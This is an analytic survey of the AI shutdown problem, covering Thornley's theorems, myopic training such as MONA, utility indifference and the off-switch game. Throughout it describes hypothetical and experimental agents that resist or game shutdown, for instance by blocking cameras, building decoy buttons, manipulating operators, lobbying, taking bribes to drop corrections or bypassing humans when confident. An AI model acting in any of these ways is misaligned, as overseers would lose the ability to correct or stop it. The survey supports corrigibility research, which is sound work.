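Any agent that simply adds up its facts, counting those at step 2 at more than two-thirds of those at step 1, has these preferences. The proof now compares ⟨10, 10⟩ with ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

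- The agent prefers to keep running. Then ⟨6, 16⟩ ≻ ⟨10, 10⟩ ≻ ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so by Transitivity it prefers a trajectory with four fewer facts at step 1 and no shutdown.
- The agent prefers to shut down. Then ⟨10, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨10, 10⟩ ≻ ⟨14, 4⟩, so it passes up four extra facts at step 1 for a trajectory with a shutdown.
- The agent is indifferent. Then both results follow, because ⟨6, 16⟩ is better than ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨14, 4⟩ is worse, and ⟨10, shutdown⟩ is level with ⟨10, 10⟩.

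Indifference at one point therefore gives no protection, because the agent would still make a sacrifice to keep running if the later step looked good enough, or to shut down if that step looked bad enough.

Let S be the trajectory that matches T until the later step, when someone presses the button and the agent shuts down. Any agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity prefers T⁺ to S, or S to T⁻, or both, wherever Patience holds. A more patient agent accepts a larger sacrifice for the same later gain. To gain six more facts at the next step, an agent that values those facts 70 per cent as much as facts now would give up anything less than 4.2 facts now. At 90 per cent the limit is 5.4, and for a perfectly patient agent it is 6.

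The agent accepts a worse first step partly to get a better later one. It prefers ⟨6, 16⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, but the theorem does not imply that it prefers ⟨6, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. How much it would give up to avoid a shutdown depends on what it expects to do with the extra time.

### Fifty facts now or 101 later

Thornley's own example has larger numbers. He thinks that any fact-discovering agent above a low standard of usefulness should prefer to find 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1. So, whatever comes afterwards, it prefers a trajectory that begins ⟨0, 101⟩ to one that begins ⟨50, 0⟩. If a shutdown comes afterwards, this gives

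⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ ≻ ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.

He also assumes that the agent gains nothing from an idle step, so it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. The agent would give up 50 facts at step 1 to avoid shutdown at step 2 and find 101 facts in that step instead.

An agent needs very little patience to prefer 101 facts one step later to 50 facts now. Even if it values everything one step later at half its value now, the 101 facts are worth 50.5, just above 50. The argument depends more on the assumption about the idle step, because only that assumption links trajectories of different lengths. An agent with a preferential gap between those trajectories could prefer 101 facts later to 50 now and still not prefer the longer trajectory.

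### From preferences to spending

The Third Theorem establishes preferences between whole trajectories. Thornley infers from them that useful agents will in many cases spend resources on preventing or causing a button press. An agent will do this only if it can influence the button, recognises that it can, and expects the results to be worth the resources. The theorem doesn't show how often all three conditions will hold.

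The Third Theorem compares trajectories as if each were certain, but an attempt to block the button can fail. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser could spend step 1 trying to block the button instead of finding 50 facts. If the attempt works, the agent finds 101 facts at step 2. If it fails, the agent shuts down with none. A perfectly patient agent would try if it thought the attempt had more than about a 50 per cent chance of success. An agent that values facts found at step 2 half as much would need a chance above 99 per cent. Both agents have the preference in Thornley's example, but only the patient one is likely to act on it.

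*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, says the theorems show that agents meeting modest conditions often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button. Thornley himself writes only that they "suggest" this. The difference matters to anyone drawing up rules, because how often real agents will do this depends on their opportunities and goals, and a proof about preferences can't establish either.

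The inference weakens one natural reply to the First Theorem, which is to train an agent to dislike interfering with its button. During training, developers could give the agent less reward whenever it blocked someone's path to the button. If it stopped, it might have learned a general aversion to interfering, or only an aversion to the methods it had tried. Thornley lists other methods that a capable agent could use, such as making a decoy button or enlisting another agent to block the path. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent might give up a lot to find a method that nobody had trained against. It might also interfere despite its aversion if the opportunity were good enough.

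### Does useful work need patience?

Without Minimal Patience, an agent would always choose the most utility at the next time step and ignore everything after it. Each action begins a new time step, so an agent that acts many times a second would look only a fraction of a second ahead. Thornley expects such an agent to look to us as if it were "flailing wildly". He argues that the more patient an agent is, the more useful it can be.

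There seems to be a market for agents that pursue long-term goals. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls long-horizon autonomy, in which agents carry out plans lasting minutes, hours or days, a defining capability of agentic AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith predicted this demand, reasoning that people and institutions have long-term objectives, such as running factories. He also thought that training on tasks with many sequential steps would probably produce far-sighted agents by default.

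Separate mathematical work relates an agent's patience to whether it avoids shutdown. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets an agent's patience, and a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ of its full value. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) shows that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they could. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training but differ in new situations. They found that a higher discount factor raises the share of these goals for which the agent avoids shutdown.

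The argument starts with a goal that favours shutdown and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the new goal favours staying on. When there are many such states, a goal that favours shutdown has many counterparts that favour staying on.

Thorstad objects to the assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. He points out that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a good reason not to read the shares as probabilities for real systems. But it doesn't change the effect of γ within the model, because replacing a state with one the agent can revisit is attractive only to an agent that values later visits.

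### Making agents impatient

If patience makes an agent willing to give something up for influence over its button, developers could train it to be less patient. Thornley suggests rewarding it more for finding facts early than for finding them late. He calls this approach promising, but warns that any increase in patience makes the agent more useful and less shutdownable.

A model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, makes it possible to put numbers on the trade. An agent earns a reward r at each step until people shut it down, which they do with probability p per step. At the start it can instead pay a cost C and spend one step on permanently removing people's ability to shut it down. In the model this always works. If the agent leaves things as they are, its expected discounted reward is

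r / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

and if it removes the risk, its reward is

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

The second column below shows what the formulas give with r = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step. The third column shows the smallest gain 20 steps later for which the agent would give up one fact now.

| Discount factor | Most it would pay to remove the risk | Later facts needed for one now |
|---|---|---|
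| 0.9 | Nothing | 8.2 |
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 48.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.999 | 908 | 1.02 |

At 0.9, the agent wouldn't remove the risk even if doing so took one step and nothing else. It would also turn down an investment that returned eight facts for one. At 0.99, it would make almost any sensible investment, but it would also give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown.

The result at 0.9 depends on shutdown being unlikely at any given step. If the chance rises to 50 per cent per step, the same agent would give up as much as 7.2 to remove it. Impatience therefore discourages agents from preparing against a distant shutdown more than it discourages them from resisting an imminent one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the related point that short-sighted agents may still tend to gather power that brings quick benefits.

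A discount factor is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a step lasts. At 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is about seven seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second and more than two months for one that acts once a day.

Another way to limit an agent's patience is to cut off its planning after a fixed number of steps. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that runs indefinitely but always plans as if the world ended N steps ahead. It never starts a project that pays off only beyond those N steps, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in its reward function about distant events do no immediate harm. In a conflict with the agent, people could also exploit its short-sightedness.

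Limiting how long the agent runs does not have the same effect. A patient agent that knows it will stop after a thousand steps has a reason to remove the limit. Boxed Myopic AI, a theoretical design from *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), avoids this by making the agent care only about reward in the current episode, which it spends inside a sealed room. The episode would end when the door opened, before the agent could use any power over the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds that the agent must also believe this, which the design guarantees only eventually, as the agent's model of the world improves. Power inside the room could still be useful to the agent. The algorithm is also intractable, so nobody can run it as it stands.

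### Borrowing foresight from an overseer

The most practical work on short-sighted agents tries to keep long-term planning by having people do it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximise only the immediate reward from each action, which included an overseer's judgement of how useful the action would be later. An agent can then take a step whose benefits come much later if the overseer expects them, but it has no incentive to give up approval now for more reward later.

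One of their tests closely resembles the shutdown button problem. An agent in a small grid world gets a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a block going in. By pushing one block in front of the camera, the agent can keep the run going and collect two rewards. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. When the overseer's judgement was accurate, the fully short-sighted agent put one block in the hole and left the camera alone, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's judgement less accurate, agents with too short a horizon failed at the task. But even with a lot of error, the agent did the job without blocking the camera at some horizon.

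In this small world, the agent was both safe and useful within a range of patience levels. The size of that range depended on how good the overseer's foresight was. The experiment doesn't show that the same range would exist for an agent with many more ways to interfere.

Impatience can even make an agent more useful when its reward is flawed. In another of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, so its programs passed them but did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with the short-sighted method scored lower on its own tests but higher on the unseen ones. Thornley's claim that impatience makes an agent less useful is about how well the agent pursues its goal, which helps people only to the extent that the goal is good.

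An agent of this kind also doesn't fit the Third Theorem well. If its utility at each step is the approval it gets, it lacks even Minimal Patience. It might still choose 101 facts later over 50 now, because the overseer approves of the plan that leads to 101. But it would have no such reason to block the button unless the overseer approved of that too. So it can have the preference that makes it useful without having a preference about shutdown, as long as the approval doesn't depend on actual outcomes. In a different test, agents went back to cheating when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on simulated outcomes instead of the overseer's own judgement.

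The method has limits that matter for shutdown. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking now. It also can't easily learn strategies that overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think the risks are too small to justify the loss in performance.

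Short-sighted training also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. It removes one incentive for long-term scheming, but a model might have picked up long-term aims elsewhere. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token (a fragment of text) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

Some evidence suggests that language models also weigh the future. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models choices between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later. The choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Larger models fitted this pattern better, which the paper interprets as a sign that they give considerable weight to the future. However, choices between sums of money are weak evidence of how a model behaves in a long task. *Temporal Preference Concepts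 and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends this kind of test partly because it separates preference from planning, but an agent needs both to interfere with its shutdown button.

### When the trade could be acceptable

Impatience reduces an agent's usefulness least when its work produces results quickly. An agent that answers questions or fixes small bugs can ignore next month without doing its job any worse. Longer projects might also be possible if people divide them into short tasks and decide for themselves which tasks are worth doing. Another advantage, Carlsmith notes, is that a short-sighted agent is more likely to give up a type of power once it has finished using it.

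The agent's horizon must also be too short for it to gain from interfering with the button. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point about systems that influence what their users want. Influence often takes several steps, during which the system forgoes other rewards, and a system with a short horizon may never gain enough to make up for them. But a short horizon rules out only some kinds of influence. If an agent could disable its button with a single command, it could benefit from doing so even with a very short horizon.

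Developers can therefore make the agent less patient, and they can protect the button so that interfering with it takes more time and resources. Thornley asks whether they can keep interference from becoming worthwhile to the agent. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, the agent in Saklakov's model leaves its button alone if disabling it means giving up five steps' worth of reward, but disables it once it finds a method that requires giving up only two.

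## Compensating the agent so that shutdown costs it nothing

Developers could compensate the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown, without changing how patient it is. Utility indifference does this by recalculating the compensation as the agent's prospects change, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button.

### The correcting term

In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives or the guard. But if it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would gain nothing by taking control. It would probably leave the detonator alone, since a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

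To set these values equal by hand, the designers would have to know how much the AI values a successful defection, and if they knew that, they could simply lower the value. Armstrong's method needs access to the utility function but no understanding of it. Let X be an event with two outcomes, where X = 1 almost certainly sets off the explosives and X = 0 does not. For any history leading up to X, let U₁ be the utility the AI expects if X = 1 and U₀ the utility it expects if X = 0. The new utility function v equals the old one, u, except in worlds where X = 1. There it is

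v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The two outcomes now have the same expected utility after every history. Armstrong proved that, as a result, the AI's decisions before X don't depend on the probability that X = 1.

Soares and colleagues used a variation of this technique in their three-step model. The agent gets its task utility, U_N, if the button stays unpressed. After a press it gets its shutdown utility, U_S, plus a correction that depends on its opening action a:

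f(a) = E[U_N | unpressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected from its task, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. The correction is fixed before the agent chooses its final action, so it doesn't affect that choice, and the agent still shuts down after a button press.

In the earlier example, the default action was worth 10 if the button stayed unpressed, and preventing or causing a press reduced this to 9. If shutting down is worth 3, the corrections are as follows.

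| Opening action | Chance of a press | Worth if unpressed | Shutdown utility | Correction | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | +7 | 10 |
| Preventing | 0.1 | 9 | 3 | +6 | 9 |
| Causing | 0.9 | 9 | 3 | +6 | 9 |

With the correction, the chance of a press no longer matters to the agent. Under a fixed reward of 10, causing a press would have had an expected utility of 9.9, because the agent would probably have avoided the loss of utility from its manipulation. Now it takes the whole loss whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any task utility, however little, just to change the chance of a press. But if it loses no task utility by manipulating, it has no reason to avoid doing so.

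### Why the available options matter

The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes Armstrong's correction as the highest utility the agent could expect from its task minus the highest it could expect from shutting down. Both amounts depend on what the agent can do.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent compares shutting down now with continuing to run and finding two facts. If two is the most it could find, the correction makes shutdown worth two facts, and the agent is indifferent. If it could also find four, the correction makes shutdown worth four, so the agent prefers shutting down to finding two. Adding a third option has changed the agent's preference between the same two outcomes. This violates Option Set Independence, an assumption of all three of Thornley's theorems.

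The violation lets the agent avoid the Second Theorem's limit, under which an agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and only one long one. The compensated agent's indifference depends on which options it has, so it can always be indifferent between shutting down and the best it could do by continuing.

These shifting values cause trouble when the agent plans ahead. As Arbital explains, the agent may disapprove of the corrections its future versions will use. If designers instead build those corrections into its utility function, the agent expects compensation for anything that makes its shutdown go worse, including its own actions.

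### Machinery that ignores the button

Soares and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an agent that must write software for heavy machinery at the start of a construction project. It could write software that safely stops the machines when someone presses the button, but this takes slightly more effort.

Suppose the task is worth 9.99 and shutdown 0 with the obedient software, while the task is worth 10 and shutdown −100 with the other software. After a press, the agent gets 0 + (9.99 − 0) = 9.99 with the obedient software and −100 + (10 + 100) = 10 with the other. The compensation term, in parentheses, cancels the damage, so the agent chooses machines that won't stop. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the gain in task value and however bad the resulting shutdown.

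The failure occurs because the agent is required to act exactly like a task maximiser until someone presses the button. A task maximiser wouldn't give up anything to make its machines obedient, so an agent that copies it won't either. Soares and colleagues say that Armstrong's later version avoids this failure but still leads the agent to take bad gambles, as if it had false beliefs.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, credit Soares and colleagues with the related point that an indifferent agent need not maintain a mechanism it uses only during shutdown. If a radio receiver's only purpose were to pick up the shutdown signal, the agent wouldn't take even a minute from its work to repair it.

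### Pressing the button after bad luck

The correction can also lead the agent to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Watching has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task utility given no press is 10. The correction makes the pressed case worth 10 as well, so the agent prefers building the arm to watching. It acts as though committing to press the button after tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

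By the same reasoning, the agent would remove an existing arm that would press the button after heads. More seriously, an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that people would switch it off. And if people tended to switch it off after news it considered very good, it would have an incentive to change those people.

Armstrong's original proposal has some protection against this. He recommended that X be something like a quantum measurement, partly so that its probability would stay constant, and his argument treats X as independent of everything before it. An agent can't make such an event depend on a coin toss. But people press a shutdown button because of what they have seen, so pressing a useful button can't be independent of earlier events.

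### Planning as if the chance of a press were fixed

Arbital describes several proposals that drop the compensation and have the agent plan as if the chance of a press were fixed. With the chance set at 25 per cent, the agent would maximise

0.75 · E[U_N | unpressed; a] + 0.25 · E[U_S | pressed; a].

The agent gains nothing by making a press of the shutdown button more or less likely, because it leaves that change out of its calculation. It would also choose the machinery that obeys the button, because it now counts a disastrous shutdown against an action.

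The agent would still try to manage the news. If an asteroid were 99 per cent likely to hit the Earth, the agent could commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hit. No press would then mean no impact, and because the agent treats "no press" as 75 per cent likely, it would act as if it had cut the risk of impact from 99 per cent to 25 per cent. Similarly, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and treat its chance of winning as 75 per cent.

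Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered replacing the arbitrary 25 per cent with the true probability. The agent would look for an action that is best given an assumed chance of a press and that actually produces that chance. In the asteroid case there may be no such action. If the agent assumes a 10 per cent chance, it prefers to press after an impact, which makes the real chance 99 per cent. If it assumes 99 per cent, it prefers to press only if the asteroid misses, which makes the real chance 1 per cent and leads it back to pressing after an impact.

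Their actual proposal had the agent imagine that someone sets the button from outside, regardless of what else has happened. An unpressed button then provides no evidence about the coin, which still has an even chance of landing heads. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and the agent won't give up anything to build it. Arbital's article raises the concern that such an agent ignores real connections between the button and other events. For example, if people would press the button only during a fire, the agent would prepare for a shutdown even when there was no fire.

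### What indifference leaves out of human control

Carey and Everitt call a design of this kind causal indifference and compare it with utility indifference. They judge both by whether the person remains in control, which they define using three properties:

- The agent is obedient if it, along with any subagents, would shut down properly whenever the person asked.
- It ensures vigilance if the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better for them than letting the agent carry on.
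- It is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

Caution rules out an agent that makes itself indispensable so that nobody dares to switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent with all three properties has an expected value of at least zero for the person.

The result proved for utility indifference is weaker. It guarantees only that the agent obeys the requests that actually arise, not that it would have obeyed others. The proof assumes that shutdown is always harmless and that every instruction has some chance of being given. It also assumes that under any plan that would be best for the task if no request were coming, the person stays vigilant and the agent can still obey later. The construction project violates this last assumption.

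Causal indifference requires only that at least one obedient policy exist, because the agent will then look for one. It makes the agent fully obedient, but the proof still assumes that the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the person vigilant.

Neither design guarantees vigilance. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, a person is equally likely to want the agent shut down or left running, and will ask for what they want unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation improves the agent's task score even on the assumption that no request will come, so even an agent that is indifferent to the button has a reason to manipulate. Both kinds of agent do so, and the person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need. On average, the person does worse than if the agent had shut down.

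### Learners that ignore interruptions

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong (2016) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In Arbital's summary of their version, pressing the button makes the agent output a null action for a few rounds. The agent is interruptible if it doesn't learn to prevent these interruptions.

Some learning methods already keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available in it, whether or not the agent gets to take that action. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions the agent actually takes. For example, one route might earn 10, except that operators interrupt half the runs and leave the agent with nothing, while another route earns 8 without interruptions. A Q-learner keeps valuing the first route at 10. A Sarsa learner's estimate falls towards 5, so it switches to the second route and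 avoids its operators.

Orseau and Armstrong also used compensation to fix Sarsa, but applied it to what the agent learns. After an interruption, they updated the agent as if it had received the reward it expected from its best action. They assumed that the agent can't modify itself and doesn't reason about its own workings. Their result therefore concerns whether learning gives the agent a reason to avoid interruptions, and it doesn't provide a way to make a self-modifying agent keep the button working.

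### A correction the agent has reason to keep

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tried to supply that reason. His correction starts from the state of the world when the button is pressed, rather than from the action before it. The agent receives V_N − V_S on top of its shutdown reward, where V_N is the reward an agent pursuing the task could expect from that moment on, and V_S is the reward an agent pursuing only shutdown could expect.

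Holtman tested the design on a simulated car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car is always worth 1. People will press the button after six steps unless the agent lobbies them to press it earlier or later, which reduces its output from ten cars to nine in each step it lobbies. Without a correction, the agent lobbied for a later press, but with Holtman's correction it didn't lobby at any level of influence he tried.

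Holtman also offered the agent a bet that produced twenty cars if it won and none if it lost. After a loss, an arm would press the button. With a correction modelled on that of Soares and colleagues, the agent bet even when its chance of winning was 30 per cent. Holtman's agent bet only when the chance was at least 50 per cent, so it no longer treated a press as good luck. But it didn't object to the arm pressing the button. Holtman relies on designers to make pressing or disabling the button take so many resources that the agent has better uses for them.

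The new correction also gives the agent a reason to protect its shutdown goal. Suppose the task would have been worth 100 and shutdown is worth 50. If the button is pressed, the agent gets 50 for shutting down, plus 100 for the lost task, minus a penalty of 50, which totals 100. If it had altered its shutdown goal, its behaviour after the press might be worth only 20 by the original standard. The penalty would still be 50, because the agent calculates it for an agent with the original goal, so the total would fall to 20 + 100 − 50 = 70.

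This protection doesn't extend to equipment. Damage to a machine needed after a button press lowers both the shutdown reward and the penalty, just as in the construction example. In one simulation, the agent wouldn't give up a single petrol car to save its ability to build electric ones. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which an agent pursuing shutdown couldn't reach a set minimum. The agent then protected its equipment and avoided building a second petrol-car line that couldn't be stopped. But it had no such reason to avoid an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because the shutdown reward counted only finished cars.

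Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, but he formally proves only that it pursues shutdown once the button is pressed, pursues its task with the added penalty until then, and has an incentive to preserve its shutdown goal. For the desiderata about manipulating the button and building subagents, he relies on simulations, design measures and informal arguments.

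The proofs assume that the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function intact. This assumption fails if someone offers the agent a large enough bribe to change that function. In one simulation, the agent accepted six petrol cars to remove its correction and then went back to lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raised the bribe required to about 5,000 cars. But Holtman warns that a large penalty could make the agent devote extensive resources to guarding against giant meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter it.

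Holtman's first proof also assumes that nothing in the environment reacts to which reward function the agent has. Otherwise the agent could build a device that would sabotage electric-car production if it detected an agent pursuing only shutdown. The device would never go off, but it would lower V_S and so raise the agent's compensation. Holtman redesigned the correction to remove this incentive and proved that the new agent behaves as required without the assumption.

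### Is every full solution ad hoc?

There is a simple argument that no general formula of this kind can fully solve the problem. The argument uses the three-step model, with some opening actions marked as preventing a button press and others as causing one. A full solution is a utility function that makes the agent avoid all the marked actions, choose the best remaining one for its task, and then pursue the task or shutdown depending on whether someone presses the button. A method of building this function from U_N and U_S is ad hoc if the function it produces depends on which actions are marked.

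The proof starts with no actions marked. The method produces a utility function, and the agent that maximises it takes some opening action, b. If designers then mark b as preventing a press, a successful method must produce an agent that doesn't take b, which requires a different utility function. The method's result therefore depends on which actions are marked. The only other requirement is that the agent have at least two opening actions, so that it has an alternative to b. The proof leaves out the condition on subagents, although designers could mark the creation of disobedient subagents as prevention.

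If the designers know which actions are marked, they can easily write down a solution. The agent gets 1 if it takes the best unmarked opening action and then the right final action, and 0 otherwise. In practice, designers can't list every way a capable agent might prevent a press.

But "ad hoc" has a broad meaning here. The proof changes which actions count as prevention while holding everything else fixed. If prevention means lowering the chance that the button is pressed, then which actions count can't change unless the probabilities do. A method that used the agent's own estimates of those probabilities would adapt without anyone listing the preventive actions, yet it would still count as ad hoc. So the argument shows that a full solution needs information about what counts as interference, but not that designers must supply it case by case.

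The probability of a press may not be enough to show whether an agent has interfered, either. An agent could do something alarming, which makes people more likely to press the button, and also injure the operator, which makes the operator less able to press it. If the two effects cancelled out, the probability of a press would be unchanged, but most people would still say that the agent had interfered.

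### How useful the compensated agent is

Until someone presses its shutdown button, the agent proposed by Soares and colleagues acts exactly like a task maximiser that is certain nobody will. It keeps all of its skill but can use it to avoid ordinary results. For example, if a coin toss decided whether it got a utility of 10 or 9, it would give up a little utility for a mechanical arm that switched it off after a 9. People would then lose a result almost as good as the 10.

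An agent that doesn't manage the news in this way still makes poor investments. Although Holtman's agent knew when people would press the button, it stopped production in the last step before the press to build an improved petrol line that it never used. It also passed up an improvement that would have doubled its output of electric cars after the press. Twenty electric cars were worth no more to it than the ten petrol cars it was already building, so the improvement had no value on the assumption that petrol production would continue.

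The first kind of waste is small when shutdown is unlikely. Suppose an investment costs K and returns R, but returns nothing if somebody presses the button first, which happens with probability p. The compensated agent invests whenever R is greater than K, although the expected return is only (1 − p)R. Its expected loss is therefore less than pK, so with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown it loses on average less than 1 per cent of what it invests. What people could lose if the agent fails to prepare for a shutdown has no similar limit.

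Designers can make the agent prepare for shutdown by compensating it a little less. When Holtman reduced the correction by a tenth, the agent no longer built lines that couldn't be stopped, but it also began to lobby a little. Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare without a reason to lobby, but designers have to decide how much weight to give the shutdown case. If they set it at 25 per cent when the real chance of a button press is 1 per cent, the agent will give up as much as 33 times as much of its task as it should for the same improvement in its shutdown.

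## Deferring because the agent is unsure what the human wants

A compensated agent is at best neutral about its shutdown button, but another approach gives the agent a reason to want the button to work. The agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but starts out unsure what they are, and has to learn about them from what she does. If she reaches for the off-switch, that is evidence that the agent was about to do something she wouldn't like. Researchers call the general framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. A CIRL agent infers the reward a person is after from her behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and looks for good behaviour.

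### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this idea to a very simple case with two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering one action. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its worth. The robot moves first and can

- act at once, bypassing the human (for example, by disabling the off-switch),
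- propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off, or
- switch itself off.

Both players get the same payoff, which is the action's worth to the human if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human decides correctly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore leaves the decision to the human and has no reason to disable the switch or press it itself.

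This still holds if the robot is confident. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.9, acting at once is worth 7, but waiting is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it isn't harmful to her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Its advantage over the next best option is

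Δ = min{P(good) × average gain, P(bad) × average loss}.

In the first example this is the smaller of 6 and 8, and in the second it is the smaller of 9 and 2. Waiting keeps the gains the robot would miss by switching off and avoids the losses it would risk by acting at once.

The result depends on the human's decision giving the robot information about the action. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 3.5 in the second example, and the robot would do better to act.

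This also explains why Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply to the robot, even though it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. The theorem concerns situations in which interfering with the button changes the chance that it is pressed, but not what follows if it is or isn't pressed. In the off-switch game, interfering does change what follows, because the robot can infer that its action is good from not being switched off only if the switch works.

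### How reliable the human has to be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the car to give the toddler an off-switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, waiting is now worth

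0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43. In the second example, waiting is worth 9 − 11e and acting at once is worth 7, so the robot waits only if e is below about 0.18. Above that, it bypasses the human. The same calculation gives the limits for a more confident robot:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the human never errs | Robot waits if e is below |
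|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain what an action is worth will defer to a human only if the human never makes the wrong decision about it.

People may block good actions and allow bad ones at different rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Waiting for the human is better than acting at once if the expected harm she would prevent exceeds the expected good she would block.

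A human can lose control of a confident robot by being overcautious, even if she catches every bad action. In the second example, a human who catches every bad action prevents an expected loss of 2. If she also stops a quarter of the good actions, she blocks an expected gain of 2.25, so the robot stops consulting her. But if she never stopped a good action, the robot would keep consulting her even if she missed most of the bad ones, because it would lose nothing by asking.

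Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a more forgiving pattern, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the human allows an action worth U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means more erratic decisions. With β at 5, she would stop the +10 action about 12 per cent of the time and allow the −20 action about 2 per cent of the time, and the robot in the second example would wait. With β at 10, the figures are 27 and 12 per cent, and it would act.

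A small chance that the human will answer wrongly can be enough to make an agent stop deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's worth to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, but if she answers wrongly more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, Rob does better to book without asking. A similar example exists for any error rate above zero, as long as the agent is confident enough.

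Alice's answer could mislead Rob because he misheard it, because she was lying, or because she was deceiving herself about what she wanted. Designers might try to make an agent assume that none of this ever happens, but Neth points out that an agent with such a naive view of people would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

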